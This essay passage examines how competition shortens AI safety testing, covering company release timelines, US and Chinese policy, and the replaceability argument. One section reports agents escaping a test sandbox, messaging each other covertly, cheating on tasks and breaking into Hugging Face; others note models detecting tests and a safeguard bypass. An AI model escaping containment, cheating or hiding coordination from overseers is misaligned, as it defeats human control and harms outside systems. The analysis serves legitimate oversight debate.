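The staff offered to hurry, but their chief executive slowed them down. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, managers had pushed to go ahead while engineers urged delay. Competitive pressure doesn't have to come from the top, because people who care about a company may try to protect its schedule without being told to.

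This is good evidence that a developer under heavy competitive pressure can delay a release for safety. It is limited evidence of how often that happens, because it is one case and the account relies heavily on Amodei, who had a strong incentive to make his company look good. The delay was also short and the result was reassuring. A worse result would have been a much harder test of the policy, because Anthropic might have lost months to its rivals instead of days.

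### From six months to days

The best-known early case of a hurried AI release is Google's chatbot Bard. Google announced Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, with a promotional example that contained a factual error about a space telescope. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI ethics reviews had overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. Google was clearly reacting to a rival, but the harm was mostly embarrassment, and Google told users Bard was an experiment.

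OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

The most specific claims about testing times come from eight people who had tested OpenAI's models as employees or outsiders and spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), they said they now had days for evaluations that would normally take months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about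 to release. The sources blamed OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Eight people are harder to dismiss than one, but readers cannot tell which tests each of them worked on or how much testing other teams did at the same time. The eight also could not know what OpenAI would have done without DeepSeek.

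The comparison with GPT-4 helps a little because it is the closest available view of OpenAI under less competition. OpenAI finished training that model in August 2022, before ChatGPT set off the current race, so some of the long testing period took place while rivals were less of a threat. But a lot else had changed by 2025. GPT-4 was a large advance with unfamiliar abilities, and OpenAI's staff had few established tests for dangerous ones. They later had a collection of tests ready to use, and some new models were smaller improvements on models they had already examined. Better preparation probably doesn't explain all of the fall in testing time from six months to a few days, but nobody outside the company can say how much was due to competition.

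More recent reports suggest that the time for safety testing has continued to shrink. In July 2026, some outside testers said they had far less time than before to study models ahead of release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share a single connection to the model, which limited how much testing each could do in that time.

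The companies' own answers suggest slightly longer periods. In the Future of Life Institute's survey that spring, companies reported the longest time that any outside tester had had continuous access to a model before release. Two of them chose "more than two weeks" over the options for more than three weeks and more than five. These answers are consistent with what the testers said, because the longest period at a company may be much longer than the usual one. The institute could not verify the answers, and four of the nine companies it assessed did not return the survey.

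Testers face other problems besides lack of time. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds tests for AI developers, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the testing organization METR, argued that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". That dependence may also explain why so many testers won't speak under their own names.

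### Can quick tests replace slow ones?

Companies reply that they can now learn more in less time. When OpenAI updated its risk framework in 2025, it said it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. It said experts would still do slower investigations to check that the automated tests measured the right things. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update came shortly after the reports of shortened testing.

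Google DeepMind checks models repeatedly during development. It fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release, but repeats the full assessment for a later version only if it finds new abilities that could undermine its earlier case for safety. Developers can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and monitor it afterwards.

Much of this is sensible. Repeating a six-month investigation for every small update would waste time that testers could spend on larger changes. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

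Automated tests work best when their designers already know what to look for. They are less likely to reveal unexpected abilities, such as those that testers took two months to find in GPT-4. Models have also become better at detecting tests, according to Chan, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave at other times.

Anthropic has given the clearest account of the limits of quick tests. By February 2026, its models could pass most of its quick, easy tests of biological knowledge. The tests could therefore no longer establish that a model was safe. Passing them didn't prove that a model was dangerous either, because answering questions about a virus is different from making one. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

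Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous complaints, because the company had little to gain by making it. It also fits the drift-diffusion model, in which decisions need much more time when the evidence is unclear. AI developers have been releasing models faster while the most important questions about them have come to take longer to answer.

Uplift trials, a slow type of safety test, have become rarer. In these trials, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomized uplift trial in its published model reports since GPT-5. As of June 2026, none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model the institute examined.

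Competition is only one possible explanation for the skipped trials. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 to be less capable than Mythos Preview and only slightly different from Opus 4.6, so another expensive trial might have added little. Whatever the reasons, developers are relying more on evidence about earlier models. That is reasonable as long as new models differ little from the ones tested, but many small changes can add up.

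A related shortcut is to test one version of a model and release another. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in its public summary. Minor changes are less worrying than the differences between vaccine factories that led to the Cutter incident, but outsiders have to take the company's word that these changes were minor.

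The timing of outside tests has another weakness. OpenAI told the institute that the company's own staff had begun to use GPT-5.5 widely before outside testers finished examining it. Tests before public release come early enough if the main danger is misuse by the public, but too late if a model can do harm while the company is still using or testing it internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, has argued that outside tests should therefore take place during training.

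### Did haste cause the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's AI models escaped from a test environment that was meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. Running as agents, which work through long tasks without step-by-step human direction, they went looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI missed several chances to stop them:

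| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the agents but decided not to stop the test. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents' activity had caused an outage. It fixed the problems it found and then resumed testing. |
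| 11 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to discover what had happened. |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several causes of the incident but does not include haste. Training had sometimes rewarded the agents for cheating. They rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. OpenAI also blamed weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to early warnings. The leaders handling the July investigation did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of the messages in May.

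OpenAI had also left out some of the protections it uses for its public products, because the test was supposed to show what the models could do without them. It is harder to justify running the test without software that reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misbehavior. OpenAI already used such software elsewhere, and it would not have had to interfere with the test. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

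METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not settle whether haste was involved. It concentrated on what the agents did and why, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Its three researchers were not investigating why OpenAI's managers had let the testing continue, so their not blaming haste is weak evidence that it played no part.

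The investigators of the incident involving OpenAI's escaping models had only six days at the company to study well over a thousand long records of the agents' work, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. To get through the records, they relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI also decided which period they could examine and did not let them use the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity.

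OpenAI resumed testing within days of the outage, before it understood what the agents had been doing. Haste could explain this, but so could poor communication between teams, or a failure to recognize the danger because the company had never seen agents cooperate like this. Better evidence of haste would be a message or witness showing that staff kept the test running to meet a release date or keep up with a rival. OpenAI's published account contains no such evidence.

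Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These disclosures make it less likely that the problem came only from OpenAI's management, but they don't separate the effects of competition from those of a shared technical problem, since all three companies were competing with each other and building similar agents.

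OpenAI delayed some of its training after the incident and changed what happens when its monitoring software raises an alert. On 27 June, the test continued because the staff on duty saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as was supposed to happen at NASA, but it helps only if the software classifies the alert as severe.

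## How does rivalry between states limit the time governments take over AI?

A government can hurry because it greatly overestimates a rival's progress. In the late 1950s, many American leaders feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental nuclear missiles than the United States.

The fear had a real basis. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had tested one successfully, and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have up to ten prototype missiles ready by mid-1959, 100 missiles about a year after the first ones were ready, and 500 within two or three years of that first date. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

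President Eisenhower had doubts. American U-2 spy planes had found few signs of missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In August 1960, the first successful spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory in one mission than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Soviet Union had only four of the missiles.

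By then the United States had made decisions it could not easily undo. The Army had been developing a medium-range missile called Jupiter and the Air Force one called Thor, and the government had planned to test both and build the better one. Less than two months after Sputnik, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy ordered production of both. The Jupiters went to Italy and Turkey, where they stood in the open and were easy targets. In October 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised to remove the ones in Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis.

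Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. In February 1961, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but in March Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast.

Fear of the Soviets wasn't the only influence on these decisions. The Army and the Air Force each lobbied for its own missile, and Eisenhower resisted some of the most expensive proposals, including a huge program of fallout shelters. But the decision to skip the comparison of Thor and Jupiter closely resembles the firm's decision to skip its month of testing, and a government that believes its rival is ahead has the same reason to skip such a step even if the lead is imaginary. In 1967, President Johnson said of what the satellites had revealed, "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor." The government had funded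 the satellites because of the same rivalry, so the rivalry also led to the evidence that corrected the mistake.

### A plan to win

The Trump administration published its main AI policy on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The law firm Wiley's summary, *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (2025), lists the policy's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan describes a race for global dominance, and its opening letter calls the plan a "roadmap to victory".

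Officials did not rush the plan. In January, Trump had given them 180 days to write it, and the government received more than 10,000 public comments. The plan also told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks. It probably had its main effect on later deliberation, because once winning is the official goal, an official who proposes a delay has to explain why it won't help China and so has more to prove than one who opposes it.

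### From 90 days to 30

The administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024. The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the tests would cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

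Officials also drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 90 days with their most advanced models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed it that day. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, so the China argument may not have been the only reason for the postponement.

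Trump signed a new version on 2 June with a 30-day limit. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable changes from the May draft. The limit was shorter, though some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the commerce secretary gained a role in consultations. Only the shorter limit would clearly help developers move faster, so it was probably a response to Trump's worry about the lead, but the order does not mention China.

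In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public might therefore wait longer than news reports suggested, since they often described the 30 days as time before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, companies don't have to take part, and the order rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory license.

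The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a secret benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. Thirty days is probably enough for officials to run such a test and warn some defenders, but they are much less likely to discover abilities that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months, which would have been too late for a 30-day review but not for a 90-day one.

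The government completed the framework's details on 3 August but kept them secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 30 days officials use, or what result would lead them to ask for more time.

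### One day to stop a release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power with much less preparation. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. It was built on the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but had strong safeguards against hacking. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had notified the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

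Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what followed:

- On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem.
- On Friday, officials told Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the models, and gave the company 90 minutes.
- Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without government approval.
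- By 10 p.m., Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

Officials therefore had about a day between Jassy's warning and the ban. In that time they had the NSA review Amazon's findings, according to Digital Today, and held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that the bypass was narrow and that other available models could do the same things.

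Later tests supported him, although the fullest account comes from his own company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also produce the exploit code included in one of Amazon's examples. By Anthropic's account, government testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass, and access returned the next day.

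A government can reasonably stop a release first and study it afterwards. It can restore a model within weeks, just as US officials resumed use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after a pause, but it cannot undo a successful cyberattack. Officials told Politico that they had used export controls as a last resort after hours of trying to persuade Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The weakness in their decision was that they did not first test a specific objection they had heard. Testing it would have helped to show whether the emergency was real, and running the same requests through a few other models would probably have taken hours or days.

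The reason officials gave Anthropic was an unspecified national security threat, not China, but worry about China seems to have made some of them more willing to act. Herrera and Nolan relay reports that the NSA had wanted emergency controls even before Fable's release, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. The administration suspected the company of having ties to China. News accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any ties.

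The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and some critics thought this explained the ban better than China or the bypass did. Sacks denied it, and the records that might settle the question are not public.

In May, rivalry with China was an argument for giving officials less time to examine models before release. In June, it may have encouraged them to block a release after only a day of deliberation. Opponents of the ban also argued that it would help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), for example, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. People can use the same rivalry to justify opposite policies, so when officials defend a policy by mentioning China, that doesn't show whether they thought carefully about China when they chose it.

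OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was delayed longer. At the government's request, the company limited it to a small group of partners on 26 June, and officials cleared it for broad release by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the two cases as evidence that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank has long opposed Trump's policies, but its description fits what happened. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) makes the same criticism and points out that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers.

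### Is China sprinting to superintelligence?

China's leaders openly want their country to lead in AI, and a 2017 State Council plan set the goal of making it the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. That goal is different from rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The published plans contain much more about using AI than about building it.

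The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is typical of China's AI policy. It aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and government, and sets targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Full Stack* (2025), by Chan and colleagues at RAND, similarly describes an industrial policy that supports everything from chips to applications, largely because of what AI can do for the economy.

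Some evidence, however, suggests that China's government is pursuing general AI. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence or, much less ambitiously, AI with many uses. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, including William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, have documented state support for several unusual routes to general AI, such as research inspired by the brain. An observer who counts only large language models could miss that work.

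Chinese companies are more explicit about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder has described it as the company's goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues that American claims about a Chinese race to superintelligence go well beyond the evidence. He had criticized talk of an AI race for years, so he was not neutral, but China's published plans mostly support him. Those plans cannot rule out a secret program, and China's leaders could change course quickly if they decided superintelligence was close.

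China also makes its own developers wait. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The reviews are largely about political content, so they are weak evidence that the government cares about catastrophic risks, but they show that it will accept some delay for something it cares about. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control over AI among the dangers.

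### How much time does the American lead buy?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate compares models that outsiders can test, and the leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

The gap in computing power seems larger. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Single sites are only a rough guide to national totals, because a country can spread its chips across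 many places or rent them abroad. Still, the figure makes a huge secret sprint using Chinese chips seem unlikely.

Suppose American companies lead Chinese ones by seven months, Chinese companies keep to their schedules, and a government review delays every American release by 30 days. The lead in released models would fall to about six months and stay there, because companies can train the next model during the review. A 90-day review would reduce the lead to four months, or to one month if it started at the four-month minimum. Stopping training would reduce the lead far more, because the lead would keep shrinking by a month every month.

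Even these figures may be too high, because if Chinese developers learn from American models after release, a later release slows them down as well. The government can also affect the lead through chip exports. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Large sales of these chips could plausibly narrow the lead more than a month of testing would, though supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

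If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one, and each day of delay would matter much more to both sides. Much of the disagreement about racing China stems from different expectations about whether this will happen.

### Should the leader slow down?

Sacks thinks the United States may be in an existential race and that regulation would make it fall behind. According to Kahn, he also feared that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing and slow down releases. Much of that fear soon proved correct, although Sacks publicly defended the decision of 12 June. He was right that officials tend to use a power to delay once they have it.

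Every test takes some time, so Sacks's first claim counts against all of them, however short or useful, unless someone compares the delay with the lead. With a lead of seven months, a 30-day review is worth the delay if it has a reasonable chance of catching something serious. His argument would be much stronger if China were only weeks behind.

Amodei shares much of Sacks's view of what is at stake. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines. Yet he wants compulsory testing and a power to block dangerous models, similar to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. He would protect America's lead by denying China advanced chips, which would give American developers more time to be careful. His company would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, and chip controls could also convince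 China that it has to hurry. But he is right that a lead does more for public safety if the leader uses some of the extra time to be careful.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence. They start from the assumption that makes racing attractive, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China believed this, it would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it succeeded. Haste would make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system, and victory could give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home. Because a greater advantage would make the race more dangerous, they conclude that both countries should prefer to cooperate.

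This is another stag hunt, and cooperation can fail in the usual ways. Leaders who accept most of Katzke and Futerman's reasoning may still race if they think the risk of losing control is tiny, or if they expect the other country to keep racing.

Talk of a race can help create those expectations. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and those of someone winning it. They argued that the language of winning can discourage cooperation and careful debate even if nobody is racing yet, and may provoke an actual race. The missile gap supports their argument, as does the remark about leading China that accompanied the end of the 90-day review.

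However, changing the language would not remove the competition. The Soviet Union did have missiles, though few, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up. A government that avoided the subject could underestimate a rival as badly as Kennedy overestimated one. The best way to address Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern is to ask officials who cite a race how far behind the rival is and how they know.

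Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that threats of sabotage could slow the AI race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. A state that saw a rival rushing to dominate AI would sabotage the project. It might start with spying and cyberattacks on the training run, and could eventually bomb data centers. If both sides expect this, neither gains much from rushing, so both can take more time.

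This works only if each side can recognize when the other is rushing for dominance. Satellites can count missile silos and large data centers, but much of AI's progress comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. A state could sabotage a harmless project by mistake, or miss a dangerous one. It might also feel that it had to attack before its rival's system became good enough to defend itself. Leaders would then have to decide under great time pressure whether to strike another nuclear power, with evidence perhaps no better than US intelligence agencies had in 1957.

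## Is "if we don't, someone worse will" a good reason to hurry?

The replaceability argument defends taking part in something dangerous on the grounds that someone else, perhaps someone worse, would otherwise do the same thing. Governments use it about rival states, and the founders of AI companies have used it about each other. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The technology will be built whether or not we take part.
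2. We would handle it better than whoever would build it in our place.
3. Our taking part would not make things worse in some other way, such as by speeding everyone up.
4. So we should take part.

If the aim is to reduce harm and the premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable. But a company could accept the whole argument and still work slowly, staying a little behind the leader and studying its models for dangers. The argument justifies hurrying only if getting there first matters enough to outweigh the mistakes that haste adds.

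People also use a weaker version that leaves out the second premise. They argue that taking part makes no difference if someone equally careless would otherwise do the same thing. That could excuse taking part, but it could hardly create a duty to do so.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to propose a new AI laboratory. The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of messages released in a lawsuit between the two men. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first."

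Altman didn't argue for the word "first", which turns a case for taking part into a case for racing, or explain what Google would do wrong. He did say that the laboratory would aggressively support all regulation. A month later, however, in a message published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. He planned to present the letter as something that starting the laboratory had led him to think about, and he suspected that more people would back it once it was out. The delay may therefore have been ordinary tactics, but it still meant starting the competing laboratory before asking for regulation.

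Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with several others that December. The next year, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if Google's DeepMind won, according to *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* (Tom's Hardware). In September 2017, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman raised the same worry about him, telling him that OpenAI existed to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI and that the control he was demanding could let him create one. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

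Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave it to others.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives another reason for building frontier models, which doesn't depend on displacing a worse developer. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need access to them. The document also acknowledges that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

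At least once, Anthropic built a model without hurrying to release it. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and released Claude the following year, when publicly available models had come closer to it in quality. This episode supports the first premise, because OpenAI's ChatGPT had already set off the boom, and one company's restraint delayed public chatbots of that quality by months at most.

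The third premise looks much weaker. OpenAI was founded partly so that Google would not be first, but its release of ChatGPT led Google to hurry out its own chatbot, Bard. Nobody knows how carefully Google would have proceeded alone, but it is hard to believe it would have moved as quickly.

### A race to the top

Amodei restated the argument several times in 2026 and changed his mind about speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so "nearly as fast", and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as a commitment to racing.

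By September, Amodei thought the pace had to slow. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of misbehaving agents could do catastrophic damage within a year.

He still held the premise about authoritarian states. In January, he had already wanted chip controls to buy time for more careful work, but he expected the pace to slow only slightly. He reached opposite conclusions about slowing down substantially while holding the same belief about who must not be first, so that belief cannot determine how fast to go.

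Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". A company is supposed to show that a careful practice is possible and then let market forces spread it. For example, he asks new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

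This mechanism is plausible and has some independent support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But all three companies later weakened their promises to pause, so competitors may follow a leader as easily when it drops precautions as when it adopts them. The mechanism also works only for practices that job candidates, customers or journalists can see and care about. Few people, for example, would turn down a job because a company had cut a biology test from three weeks to two.

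Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages others to do both. He points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example would have less force. The case for leading depends on how much less, because only the lost influence could justify the extra speed, and neither of them offers a way to measure that loss.

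### What the numbers have to be

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to join a race against one rival. If it stays out, the rival succeeds with probability 0.9 and, if it succeeds, causes a disaster with probability 0.20. The risk of disaster is therefore 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18.

If the developer joins, one of the two is certain to succeed, and each has an even chance of being first. The developer is more careful, so the risk is 0.10 if it wins and 0.20 if the other does. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, plus whatever its entry adds by speeding everyone up. Joining reduces the risk only if this addition is below 0.03.

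A little haste would use up that margin. If competition raised each developer's risk by a fifth, to 0.12 and 0.24, the total risk would be back at 0.18.

More generally, write $q$ for the rival's chance of success if the developer stays out, $r$ for the rival's risk, $u$ for the developer's own risk and $w$ for its chance of winning. Joining reduces the risk of disaster when the added risk $a$ satisfies

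$$a < w(r-u) - (1-q)r.$$

The first term on the right is the benefit of having the careful developer win some of the time. The second is the cost of making sure that somebody builds a technology that might otherwise not have been built. The table changes one number at a time:

| Change to the example | Risk if it stays out | Risk if it joins, before added haste | Room for added haste |
|---|---|---|---|
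| None | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Rival is certain to succeed alone | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Rival has a 75% chance alone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Rival has a 50% chance alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | None |
| Developer's own risk is 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Developer has a 20% chance of winning | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Developer has an 80% chance of winning | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, and a moderate error in one of them can reverse the answer. The table still shows why both sides of the debate can sound sensible. Someone who is sure that the rival will succeed and that the newcomer is much safer will see a strong case for joining.

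The last row is weaker support for hurrying than it seems. The risk falls there because the careful developer wins more often, but hurrying also makes that developer less careful. Suppose it can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% by cutting some tests. The total risk then stays below 0.15 only if the developer's own risk stays below about 0.129. If the rival also hurries, and its risk rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the limit drops to about 0.107 even if the developer keeps its 70% chance of winning, so the developer would have to speed up a great deal while giving up almost no safety.

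These sums also leave out time. A technology that would arrive anyway might arrive later, and people could use the delay. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to learn how to make models behave as intended. If he is right, reaching those levels a year sooner would increase the risk by a comparable amount, and Anthropic's competition with other companies has probably sped up their arrival by some amount.

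He partly answers this in his essay, where he argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. On this view, speeding up development in the early years did less harm than speeding it up now. This is a fair point about research, but it is less convincing about legislation and public debate, which could have benefited from the extra time however weak the models were.

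### George the chemist

Philosophers have argued about replaceability since the 1970s, often using weapons as the example. In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams imagines George, a chemist who needs work and has small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that whoever takes the job instead would probably pursue the research "with greater zeal".

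Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* explains that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, should tell George to take the job. Williams objected that people have commitments that give their lives direction. He argued that a theory is wrong about what it means to act on one's own convictions if it requires George to drop his commitments whenever someone else's plans make that efficient.

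George's case is a poor precedent for hurrying, though, because he does good in the laboratory only by working less zealously than the chemist who would otherwise have the job. A company that joins a race because its rivals are reckless, and then works as fast as they do, is like George taking the job and working as zealously as the other chemist would have.

Glover defended the utilitarian side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He observed that most people don't take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that it is hard to refute if only consequences count. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover accepted that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he thought people too easily conclude that their acts make no difference because they overlook small or indirect effects.

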